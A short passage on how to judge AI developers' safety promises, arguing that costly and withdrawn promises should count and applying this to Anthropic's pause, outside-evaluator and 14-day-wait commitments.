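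Promises are most informative when their condition came true and keeping them required a sacrifice. Suppose a developer has made 20 promises, the conditions for eight have arisen, and it kept seven of those eight. If five of the seven required no sacrifice, it kept only two of the three that did. A list of a developer's promises should include withdrawn ones, or a company could achieve a perfect record by cancelling each promise just before it came due. Anthropic's promise to pause would be listed as withdrawn and its promise to admit outside evaluators as kept. Its promise of a 14-day wait would stay open until it has trained another frontier model and the evaluators can check when researchers began using it.
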